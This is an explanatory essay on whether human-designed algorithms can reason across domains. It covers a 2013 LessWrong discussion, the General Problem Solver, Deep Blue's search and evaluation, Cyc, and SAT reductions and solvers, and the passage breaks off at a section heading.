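# Task-specific algorithms and general intelligence: can human-designed algorithms reason across domains?

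## The question and its terms

A task-specific algorithm is a procedure that someone designed for one job, such as playing chess or finding the weekday of a given date. General intelligence is the ability to work out methods for new tasks in many fields. Computers using task-specific algorithms have long beaten people at single tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts, which Kasparov could have learned in an afternoon.

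Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what separates task-specific algorithms from general intelligence. Some think the difference is one of kind, so that no amount of work on a chess program leads towards a mind like Kasparov's. Others think it is one of degree: some methods work on a wider range of problems than others, and people's methods work on a very wide range. A few deny that general intelligence exists, even in people. A related question is whether an algorithm designed by people could reason across fields the way people do. The answer depends a good deal on which part of the work the designers did.

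### Terms

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. A very old example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats the division with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing remains. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the last one above zero, 6, is the answer. A person can carry out these steps without understanding why they work.

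A domain is a family of tasks that share objects and rules. Chess is a domain because picking a move, solving a mate-in-two puzzle and judging whether an endgame is a draw all involve the same pieces and legal moves. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, is another. The boundaries between domains are partly convention, so whether a program works across domains can depend on where they are drawn. For example, a program that plays both chess and Go works across domains only if the two games are counted separately rather than grouped under "board games".

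Brute-force search means trying very many possibilities by machine, with little knowledge of which are promising. Suppose a van must visit a number of towns and return home by the shortest route. With n towns, counting home, there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten towns give 181,440 trips, which a laptop can check in a moment. Twenty give about 6 × 10^16, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need nearly two years. So programmers add knowledge, often as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is often right but not guaranteed to be. One example is always driving next to the nearest unvisited town, which usually gives an acceptable route quickly but occasionally gives a bad one.

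A task-specific algorithm has steps or stored knowledge that fit one task and do not work outside it. In the 1880s Christian Zeller, a German clergyman, published a formula that finds the weekday of a date by adding a few terms based on the day, month and year, then taking the remainder after division by seven. It is fast and never wrong, but its constants encode the lengths of the months and the leap-year rule, so it works only for that calendar. The distinction is not always this clear. Euclid wrote his greatest-common-divisor algorithm for whole numbers, but it works just as well on polynomials (expressions such as x² − 1), which nobody had in his day.

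General intelligence is the hardest of these terms to define. The wiki entry *General intelligence* explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn vastly more domains, including many for which evolution gave them no instinct. The entry supposes, for the sake of argument, that this ability comes from a set of factors that human brains have and chimpanzee brains lack. It adds that not every researcher accepts the term. The chimpanzee comparison does little to settle the dispute over kind and degree, since the difference in brain size is one of degree and the missing factors might be little more than that.

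### The 2013 exchange

In June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who works on the dangers of advanced AI, posted a draft paper called "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI. The paper dealt with machines that build successors with the same goals. The post has 259 comments, and a fair number of them were instead about the broader question of whether AI research had made any progress towards general intelligence.

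One commenter, who admitted to being far outside their expertise, had the impression that computers' impressive feats on human tasks all relied on some mixture of brute force and "task specific algorithms generated by humans". Neither seemed to the commenter to have anything to do with how people draw inferences. The commenter compared the situation to a family of hard computing problems in which, supposedly, every problem needs its own clever method. Other participants disputed this comparison on technical grounds.

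To explain how task-specific algorithms made by humans differ from general intelligence, the respondent said that humans choose a problem and then design an algorithm that solves it better. On this view, the history of computing already shows general intelligence at work. The respondent did not expect this arrangement to change fundamentally, but allowed that it might.

The sceptic answered that a general intelligence can construct algorithms across domains, and that no impressive AI system had yet done so. A general AI should be able to prove the following, and thousands of other such statements:

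- the Weil conjectures, on how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems
- the geometrization conjecture, which divides every closed three-dimensional space into pieces that each carry one of eight standard geometries
- Monstrous Moonshine, an unexpected link between the largest of the exceptional finite symmetry groups and a function from number theory
- the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry
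- the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, which extracts information about the solutions of differential equations from the shape of the space on which they live
- the virtual Haken conjecture, roughly that a large class of three-dimensional spaces become easy to cut up along surfaces once one partly unwraps them

Mathematicians had already proved all six. A few are related (two concern three-dimensional spaces, two involve finite groups), but knowing how to prove one helps little with most of the others. The sceptic granted that work on the classification might turn up structures of some use for the Atiyah–Singer theorem, but thought they would help only a little. The sceptic saw AI research as similar to an effort to prove such theorems one at a time, and thought that creating a single algorithm to prove them all was a very different problem.

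The sceptic also required that the algorithm not be "over-fitted to the data". A program that stored the six proofs could print them all without having any mathematical ability. This condition matters more now than it did in 2013, because a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, has very probably been trained on the published proofs. Reciting them would therefore not be evidence of mathematical ability. The list illustrates breadth, but a test would need new theorems.

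Another participant objected to the premise that existing algorithms were all domain-specific. Their office-mate was building a parser, a program that works out the meaning of sentences, without having taken a linguistics class. The office-mate had picked up a little linguistics from talks and was following earlier work by people who knew the subject, but the methods were fairly general and needed only some tuning for the task. The participant agreed that few systems worked in several domains, but attributed this to wider technical difficulties, such as inferring causes that the data do not show directly, rather than to a fundamental barrier. The thread also included a warning that one can always call a very broad class of problems "just another narrow task" once a method solves it, and can keep doing so all the way up to human intelligence.

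Most of the sceptic's complaint holds as a description of 2013. The blunt reply is right that a person with a computer is a very general problem-solver, but Deep Blue without the person can only play chess. The parser shows that a designer may need to supply much less knowledge than one would guess, though somebody still had to look at the task and do the tuning, and earlier linguists had supplied some of the rest. The two sides' real disagreement was about where the work of fitting a method to a task took place, and whether it mattered that this happened in a person's mind.

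### What people design

Every AI program is human-designed at some level, but programs differ greatly in how directly their designers specify how to do the task. The phrase "human-designed algorithm" obscures this difference.

People can design the solution itself, as Zeller did with his calendar formula. In this case the answer to the title question is no, because a solution to one task does not reason across domains unless its designer has solved a much larger class of problems without realizing it, as Euclid did on a small scale.

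People can instead design a learner, an algorithm that starts without a method for a task and produces one from data or practice. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, was largely the product of a learner. According to *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break previous records in chess, and the same algorithm also excelled at Atari video games. Deep Blue's algorithm did not have this range. But the systems that a general learner produces may each be as narrow as a hand-written program. Hernández-Orallo (2019) pointed out that game-playing systems of this type must relearn from scratch when a game changes slightly, even though the technique behind them, deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with a large neural network), is general-purpose.

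For designed learners, the answer is open and depends on whether the question is if the same learner can succeed in many domains, or if a single trained system can handle an unfamiliar task without further training. The textbook chapter *Future of AI*, in *Deep Learning with Python*, is doubtful about the second. It describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves", meaning formulas with many adjustable numbers fitted to large amounts of data, and argues that they struggle to adapt to novelty. If that were true of every trained network, a person would have to step in, or the network would have to be retrained, each time the task changed. Experiments can settle whether it is true of every trained network.

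Finally, people can design a search algorithm that is, in a sense, universal and short enough to fit on a page. It goes through every possible program in order of length, running them in turns so that one that never stops cannot hold up the others, and halts when a program produces an answer that passes a check. It needs no built-in knowledge of chess, groups or calendars. If a correct answer can pass the check and some program produces one, the search will eventually succeed. The difficulty is the time it takes, because there are about 1.6 × 10^60 programs exactly 200 bits long, which is the length of twenty-five characters of ordinary text.

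*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes a possible middle ground between narrow algorithms and universal ones that are hopelessly slow. Its Compact General Intelligence Hypothesis holds that there is a class of optimisation algorithms that people could not break down into narrower ones, and that works universally for the domains that occur in the real world. The restriction to real-world domains matters because they may share enough structure for one efficient method to exploit, even if the set of all conceivable problems does not. If the hypothesis is true, somebody could in principle write down an algorithm for general intelligence. The essay places the hypothesis at one extreme of a spectrum and says the truth is probably near one end or the other. In the rival view, intelligence is a large collection of narrow methods, and getting better at one domain does little for the next.

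### Kind, degree or illusion

People who see a difference in kind argue that a narrow system has no way to reach new understanding. A chess program would not learn physics even if it ran for a thousand years, because none of its steps could lead there. A person can form a new concept, use it to solve problems and then build further concepts on it. The argument is persuasive for chess programs but weaker for systems that learn, because nobody wrote their internal methods and nobody can determine their limits from the code. Its defenders still need to explain what those systems are missing.

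If Anyone Builds It treats generality as a matter of degree. Humans have built machines that fly faster than any falcon and dive deeper than any whale, though their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. But human intelligence is not universal, because people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs within a game's time limits. On this view, AlphaGo's algorithm is more general than Deep Blue, and a human is more general than either. The book concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that its authors cannot measure the range of environments a mind can handle. It recommends asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

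One of their own examples lends some support to the opposing view. Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice separately memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the trips she knows, but only Beth can drive somewhere new without directions or find a way round the rush hour. Someone patient enough could replace the map with an enormous list of routes, but nobody would learn a town that way. It is fair to say that Beth has a different sort of knowledge, even if the two women's abilities differ only by degrees.

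The third position is that general intelligence is an illusion. Its best-known defender is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) replies that he has shown only that nobody is competent at every possible problem, which does not rule out the capacity to become competent in new domains.

These positions are hard to test as they stand. An easier question to answer, for any system that performs well, is who or what supplied the part that fits the task. Zeller supplied it for his formula, and training supplied most of it for a trained Go player. A system might also supply that part itself when it meets the task, which is what the sceptic of 2013 was asking for.

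The question is who or what turned a general ability into a method for the task at hand. People wrote the learning program, but crediting them with its discoveries for that reason would also mean crediting Kasparov's moves to evolution and his trainers. Such remote credit applies to every system, so it can't distinguish between them. Even the nearest source can be hard to identify. In a journal editorial, Thorisson, Nivel and colleagues used the term "self-programming" for a computer system's ability to program its own actions, and noted that people interpret the term in several ways. If a program rewrites its own code only by choosing from options its designer wrote for one game, the designer still supplied the part specific to that game.

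## Programs written by hand

When people write every part of a program by hand, anyone who reads the code or its documentation can see which parts would work for any task and which work for only one. The General Problem Solver (GPS) and Deep Blue had nearly opposite aims. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing GPS in 1957 to find out how much of problem-solving is the same for every problem. Deep Blue's team wanted to beat the world chess champion.

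### The General Problem Solver

GPS grew out of the Logic Theory Machine, an earlier program that the same three people wrote to prove theorems in elementary logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the overall organisation of GPS. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documented one version routine by routine, so we know fairly exactly what the program contained.

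Its method was means-ends analysis, which compares what one has with what one wants and looks for an action that reduces the difference. If that action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal. Someone who wants to be in another city might decide to fly, notice that planes leave from the airport, and so start working out how to get to the airport. GPS did this with three types of goal:

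- **Transform** one object into another. The program compares the two. If they match, it has finished. If they do not, it picks an important difference and sets up a goal of reducing it.
- **Reduce** a difference. The program looks the difference up in a table that lists the operators (permitted actions) likely to remove it, and sets up a goal of applying one of them.
- **Apply** an operator to an object. If the object has the form the operator requires, the program applies it and gets a new object. Otherwise it sets up a goal of bringing the object into that form.

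Each goal can produce subgoals, so the goals form a tree. When a branch fails, the program backs up and tries another operator.

Newell's guide includes a run on a small logic problem, and the web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* prints a version that takes sixteen goals. The program has to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, using only fixed rules for rewriting formulas. In words, the starting formula is "R, and if not P then Q", and the target is "Q or P, and R". The run goes roughly as follows:

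1. R is on the left in the starting formula and on the right in the target. The table links a difference in position to the rule that A·B may become B·A. Applying the rule gives (¬P ⊃ Q)·R.
2. The left half now contains "if … then" where the target has "or". One rule that the table suggests does not fit, because the program would first have to remove the very difference it is working on. The program rejects this subgoal as no easier than the goal it came from.
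3. Another rule turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B". With ¬P in place of A, the two negations cancel, which gives (P ∨ Q)·R.
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule also works for "or" and gives (Q ∨ P)·R, which is the target.

The three types of goal contain nothing about logic, and Newell kept the code that handled them strictly apart from the rest. This core took up about 4,700 words of memory (a word was the computer's basic unit of storage). Everything specific to a subject went into a part he called a task environment. The one for logic took up another 2,100 words, and the one for a river-crossing puzzle took up 900. By this measure, more than two-thirds of the program that solved logic problems was general.

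The Tower of Hanoi, which a later version of GPS solved, is a good illustration of what a task environment had to contain. In this puzzle, discs of different sizes form a pile on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the pile on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The programmer had to supply roughly the following:

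| | Logic | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Formulas | Arrangements of discs on pegs |
| Operators | Rules for rewriting formulas | Moving a disc from one peg to another |
| Differences | Wrong order, wrong connective, wrong sign and so on | A given disc is on the wrong peg |
| Ranking of differences | Which differences are harder to remove | The larger the disc, the harder |
| Table of connections | Which rules change order, which change connectives | For each disc, the moves of that disc |

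Suppose three discs are on peg A and the target is peg C. The hardest difference is that the large disc is on A, so the program sets the goal of moving it to C. This requires the other two discs to be on B. The medium disc cannot move to B until the small disc is out of the way, on C. The program therefore moves the small disc to C, the medium disc to B, the small disc on top of it, and the large disc to C. The same reasoning brings the other two discs to C in three more moves, for a total of seven, the fewest possible.

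The program's success depends heavily on how the programmer ranks the discs. If the smallest disc were ranked as the most important, the program would put it on C at once, where it would block the other two. Someone who knows to deal with the largest disc first has already understood most of the puzzle. Still, the programmer has to supply only a few facts, and all 1,023 moves of the shortest solution with ten discs follow from them.

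For other tasks the hint is harder to find. In the river-crossing puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals on either bank must never outnumber any missionaries there. Counting the people who still have to cross seems a natural way to measure the difference between the current state and the goal. But every solution includes a crossing in which two people row back, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. A method based on always reducing differences needs extra help to get past this point.

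This puzzle also needed new code. Its boat trips did not fit the format Newell had used for rules of logic, so a separate routine carried them out. Some runs also used their own top-level routine, because Newell wanted the program to imitate people working with physical pieces, who often remembered only the starting, current and previous positions. He thought this routine was reasonably general but said nobody had tried it on another task.

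Newell also considered what it would take to add a third subject, trigonometric identities. As a checklist he used the list of information for logic, which had eighteen entries, from the list of operators to tests that spot pointless steps. He advised starting from an existing task environment but warned that the job still required an intimate knowledge of GPS's internal workings. A student who has learned logic can start on trigonometry without help from an expert on the brain, but GPS needed an expert on its own program.

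George Ernst, working with Newell, later made it easier to describe new tasks to the program, and the final version handled eleven kinds of task. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing, these included symbolic integration, measuring out water with jugs, and parsing simple sentences. This was a remarkable range for the 1960s, far wider than that of any chess program. But most of the problems were small, and a program written specifically for one of them would usually have done better.

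GPS stalled for several reasons. One was that a person had to choose how to represent each task, and the choice could make a problem easy or hopeless. GPS could not find a good representation itself. Representation became a subject of research, and *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) took it up. Solving a problem also did not normally improve GPS's table of connections, so it did not get better at logic problems with practice.

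Another reason was the growth of the tree of goals. GPS-2-2 had about 16,000 words of memory for work in progress, and each goal took 100 to 150 words, so 110 to 160 goals would have filled it. After that, the program had to move goals to slower storage. A larger computer would have helped only a little, because if every goal leads to three more, the tenth level below the first contains 59,049 goals. The tree stayed small when the table of connections pointed to the right operators, but in those cases the programmer had already supplied much of the answer.

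GPS is therefore mixed evidence on whether people can design a general algorithm. It used the same core for logic, puzzles and integration, and means-ends analysis is a recognisable part of how people think. However, the size of the core overstates how much of the problem-solving it did. The 900 words for the river crossing already specified what counts as a position, a move and an improvement, which a person new to the puzzle has to work out.

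Most of AI took a different course. Newell (1983) wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that the field advanced largely by tackling one task after another, first with crude programs and then with better ones. Chess is probably the clearest example.

### Deep Blue

A chess program must choose a move whose value depends on what the opponent does next. Minimax, the standard method, assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program is playing White and can play move A or move B. If Black's replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White, Black would choose the 3, so A is worth 3. If the replies to B lead to positions worth 1 and 9, Black would choose the 1, so B is worth only 1 and White should play A. The program works backwards from the furthest positions it has examined, giving each earlier position the highest value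 it can lead to if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions where its search stops with an evaluation function, a formula that looks no further ahead. A very simple one counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Better ones add terms for features such as king safety or a rook on an open file, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its importance. *Deep Blue*, by three of the machine's builders (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), reports that the evaluation function of the 1997 version had over 8,000 features, compared with about 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996.

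Minimax is difficult to use in chess because it must examine so many lines. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead, four by each side, means examining 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, that would take more than three hours for a single move.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with far less computation. In the example above, the program has already calculated that A is worth 3 when it starts on B. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 1, so B can be worth at most 1. The program can therefore drop B without examining the other reply, which leads to a position worth 9. In a real game, the part that it drops may contain billions of positions.

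How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it always examined the best move first, it would need only 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 lines, or about 3 million, to look eight half-moves ahead. Deep Blue could examine 3 million positions in about a sixtieth of a second. The exponent halves because the program needs only one good reply to show that a move is bad, so only about every other level of the tree branches fully.

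The effect is larger for deeper searches. Twelve half-moves give about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ lines, which would take over 500 years to search at the same speed. Perfect pruning would leave about 3.7 billion, which would take 18 seconds, well within the roughly three minutes a player has per move in a tournament. No program orders its moves perfectly, because a program that could do so would not need to search. But rough guesses help a good deal, such as trying captures first or starting with the move that looked best in a shallower search.

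Deep Blue got this speed from special hardware. It was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Software on the ordinary processors searched the first part of each line of moves, and the chips searched the last few half-moves. Each chip contained a generator of legal moves, an evaluation function and a controller for alpha-beta search. Slides about the chip for Hot Chips, a processor design conference, give an average of 200 million positions a second for the whole machine. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report speeds from about 100 million a second in positions full of forcing moves to about 200 million in quiet ones.

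Deep Blue also used stored chess knowledge. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions so the machine could play its first moves without searching. When a game went beyond the opening book, a summary of some 700,000 grandmaster games influenced its choices. For endings with very few pieces, it could look up the correct result in a database.

Suppose the team had wanted to turn the machine into a draughts player. They could have kept some of this and would have had to replace the rest:

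| Part of Deep Blue | Use in another two-player board game |
|---|---|
| Minimax and alpha-beta pruning | Works unchanged |
| Software that divides the search among processors | Works with small changes |
| Search extensions (looking further along forcing lines) | The idea works, but a check in chess has no equivalent in draughts |
| Move generator | Useless, because the chips contain the moves of chess pieces |
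| Evaluation function | Useless, apart from the idea of adding up weighted features |
| Opening book and grandmaster games | Useless |
| Endgame databases | Useless, though the method of computing them would work |

The parts that carry over are textbook methods that a student can program in a day. The team spent years on the other parts, which the search needed to find legal moves and distinguish good positions from bad ones. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, also searched ahead but learned its evaluations by playing against itself.

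### Was it brute force?

Deep Blue is known as the classic brute-force machine. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Denning and Lewis attributed its victory mainly to speed, since it could search billions of moves in the time a person needs for perhaps hundreds. The project's early history partly supports this view. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu recalled that the team initially emphasised search speed. One of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if a chess computer like Belle, a leading machine of the early 1980s, became about a thousand times faster.

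By the time of the 1997 chip, speed had become a secondary priority, according to the slides for Hot Chips. The designers aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books, along with new terms for every known weakness of computer players. They also planned extra, reprogrammable hardware in case further weaknesses turned up. These aims made the chips more work to design. Deep Thought's move generator had about 36,000 transistors and took about six months to design, while the chip that succeeded it had over a million and took over three years.

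Campbell, Hoane and Hsu named five factors in Deep Blue's success. A single-chip search engine and a massively parallel system made it fast. Search extensions used some of that speed to look deeper into promising lines. The evaluation function and grandmaster games supplied knowledge of chess.

The label "brute force" fits Deep Blue's search but hardly fits the way it evaluated positions. Leaving aside search extensions, the machine considered every legal move down to a certain depth, dropping only lines that alpha-beta pruning had shown to be irrelevant. A grandmaster ignores most legal moves at a glance. At the end of each line, however, Deep Blue judged the position using thousands of pieces of chess knowledge.

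Between Deep Blue's loss to Kasparov in 1996 and its victory in 1997, the team roughly doubled its speed and redesigned its evaluation function. It is difficult to say which change was responsible for the victory. Separating their effects would have required a series of games against an opponent of Kasparov's strength, using the new speed with the old evaluation function, or the old speed with the new one.

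But the answer would not make Deep Blue more general. A machine that generates only chess moves cannot play draughts, however fast it runs, and knowledge about king safety in chess would not help. In 2013 a LessWrong commenter attributed the achievements of computers to a mixture of brute force and task-specific algorithms, a description that fits this particular machine rather well.

### Expert systems and Cyc

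Another way to make a hand-written program more general is to keep adding knowledge to it. Expert systems, which became popular in the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. One of the most successful was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed in 1980 for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It selected the components for a computer order based on the customer's requirements. By 1986, according to American Scientist, it was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. But specialists often could not express what they knew as rules, and early medical systems made mistakes that no doctor would make.

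Douglas Lenat thought that such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. In 1986 he estimated that the project would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. Lenat (1995) gave examples of what the program needed to know, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. By then Cyc had about a million such statements. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the plan was for people to enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to continue learning by itself, by reading texts and running its own experiments.

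Cyc's staff found common sense by looking for places where a writer takes it for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. A member of staff would make this knowledge as general as possible, for example by saying that animals have heads, and then write it in formal logic. One general rule could replace many specific ones. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is a trout, and so on for the 10,000 most common types of living thing would take about a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead connected Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

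As a result, Cyc could answer many questions that nobody had prepared it for, such as how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. In this limited sense, a hand-written program did reason across domains. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's customers, which sought its help with problems involving terrorism, insider trading and databases. But Cyc was slow to find a use. In 2016, after 31 years, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described it as only then ready for one.

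The breakthrough that Lenat had predicted did not arrive. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the project's total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp, the company that developed Cyc, is secretive, which makes this verdict hard to check from outside. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed.

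By Lenat's own account, a single general theorem prover could in principle have drawn every conclusion from Cyc's rules, but it was far too slow, so the staff wrote special-purpose reasoners to do most of the reasoning. Some of these were quite broad, such as one that handled chains of relations (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way). Others did a single job, such as solving quadratic equations or balancing chemical ones. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the staff would show its reasoning to human experts, ask how they avoided so many steps, and often write another reasoner based on the answer. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

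Cyc's general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Lenat's team eventually noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, over decades, and they switched it off around 2013. According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

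## One algorithm for many problems

The General Problem Solver needed a new task environment for every subject, and Cyc's staff kept writing new reasoners. Another approach is to keep the algorithm fixed and rewrite each problem in a form it can process. If a timetable and a circuit diagram can both be written in the same form, one program can work on either.

The sceptic of 2013 thought this did not work for NP-complete problems, a family of hard computing problems. People had found fast algorithms that solved some of these problems with high probability, and others that gave nearly optimal answers. But the sceptic wrote that nobody could carry such an algorithm over to a different NP-complete problem and keep it fast. This claim is largely wrong about exact answers. It is right about many approximate answers, though there is a very broad exception.

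### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. One example is whether a road network connects two given towns. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a round trip through 50 given towns can be shorter than 2,000 km. A computer can check a proposed trip by adding up the distances, but finding a short enough trip may be much harder.

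Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers suspect it does not, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If a program can quickly turn any question about timetables into a question about routes with the same answer, then a fast algorithm for routes also gives a fast algorithm for timetables. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it.

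In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of several variables to have a stated value. The question is whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Cook described the run of a checking program in this form, with variables for the contents of the computer's memory at each step and conditions that make each step follow from the one before. Every problem in NP has a checking program, so the same method works for all of them.

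A year later Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems, and researchers have since found thousands. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*, mention the problems of fitting disks into a square without overlaps and deciding whether a player of the board game Settlers of Catan can win on the next turn.

So a polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them. This is also true of an algorithm that makes random choices, as long as it is very likely to be right on each input. Nobody has found either. The sceptic had in mind fast algorithms that succeed on most inputs, and these may indeed fail to carry over to other problems. Another participant in the thread invented a problem that shows why. If a string of n bits starts with exactly √n zeros (rounded down) and then a 1, the task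 is to solve the rest as a SAT problem. Otherwise, the task is to say whether the number of ones is odd. The problem is NP-complete, but only about one in 2,000 strings of 100 bits starts in the required way, so a program that only counts ones is right on almost all of them. That program is useless for SAT, because a reduction from SAT produces only the rare, hard strings.

### A timetable as a SAT problem

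Suppose a college has to fit exams in algebra, biology, chemistry and drama into three time slots. Every pair of subjects except biology and drama has some students in common, so there are five conflicts. The translation uses twelve variables, one for each combination of exam and slot. For example, "algebra-1" is true if the algebra exam is in slot 1.

| Requirement | Example of a condition | Number of conditions |
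|---|---|---|
| Every exam has a slot | algebra-1 or algebra-2 or algebra-3 is true | 4 |
| No exam has two slots | algebra-1 or algebra-2 is false | 12 |
| Conflicting exams are in different slots | algebra-1 or biology-1 is false | 15 |

A solver that receives these 31 conditions might return algebra-1, biology-2, chemistry-3 and drama-2 as the true variables, which someone can read as a timetable. If one student then signed up for both biology and drama, there would be three more conditions and no solution.

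The same conditions describe a graph-colouring problem. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some joined by lines (edges). Colouring it means giving each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The exams are the vertices, the conflicts are the edges and the slots are the colours. The solver needs no code specific to exams or colours.

This method was already routine in 2013. One participant in the thread knew from computer security papers that people converted all sorts of problems to SAT and gave them to an off-the-shelf solver. So one algorithm can solve many NP-complete problems, at least for exact answers, but it may take far too long.

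### How a SAT solver works

Brute force soon becomes hopeless for SAT, as it does for delivery routes. ERR Novaator's Estonian article *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* gives the example of choosing guests for a party, where 266 possible guests give more guest lists than there are atoms in the known universe.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. ("Clause" is the technical term for a condition.) It repeats the following steps:

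1. Guess the value of a variable.
2. Work out what follows. If only one variable could still satisfy a condition, give it the value that does so.
3. If some condition can no longer hold, trace the contradiction back to the choices that caused it, and add a new condition that rules out that combination.
4. Go back to the point where the new condition first forces a value, and continue from there.

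The solver stops when it has given every variable a value that satisfies all the conditions, or when it reaches a contradiction that does not depend on any guess, which means there is no solution.

Suppose a host knows that Ben comes if Anna does, that Clara comes if Anna and Paul both do, and that Ben and Clara refuse to attend together. The solver guesses that Paul is coming, then makes 20 guesses about other people, then guesses that Anna is coming. Ben and Clara would then both come, which is a contradiction. The solver traces the contradiction to its guesses about Paul and Anna and adds the condition that at least one of them stays away. It then returns directly to its guess about Paul, drops the 20 unrelated guesses, and concludes that Anna is not coming. A program that only backtracked might rediscover the same contradiction for each of the more than one million combinations of the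 other 20 guests.

Solvers also use heuristics, such as guessing first the variables that have recently been involved in contradictions. In this way a solver adapts to each problem. In the party example, it found the conflict between Paul and Anna, which was not stated in the problem, and added a condition that applies only to that party. But a solver normally discards these conditions when it finishes, so it does not get better at timetables by solving many of them.

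CDCL solvers often handle chip-design problems with millions of variables, and they have also settled a question in mathematics. The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to prove that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. The solvers were general, but the three researchers split the problem into about a million parts with a heuristic they had tuned for it.

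These solvers fail on some much smaller problems. If a college has 21 exams that all conflict with each other and only 20 slots, a child can see that no timetable is possible. The SAT version has just 420 variables, but a plain CDCL solver will probably not finish. Its reasoning amounts to combining two conditions at a time to get a third, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any proof of this type grows exponentially with the number of exams. The solver cannot count. Programmers have built solvers that can, and these solve the problem easily, but somebody had to notice that the ability was missing and add it.

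Specialised programs can also far outperform general ones. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers using software written for this type of problem needed another 14 months, and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, to prove that no shorter trip existed. A simple SAT translation, with a variable for every place and every position in the trip, would have had about 624 million variables even without encoding the distances.

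### What a translation can lose

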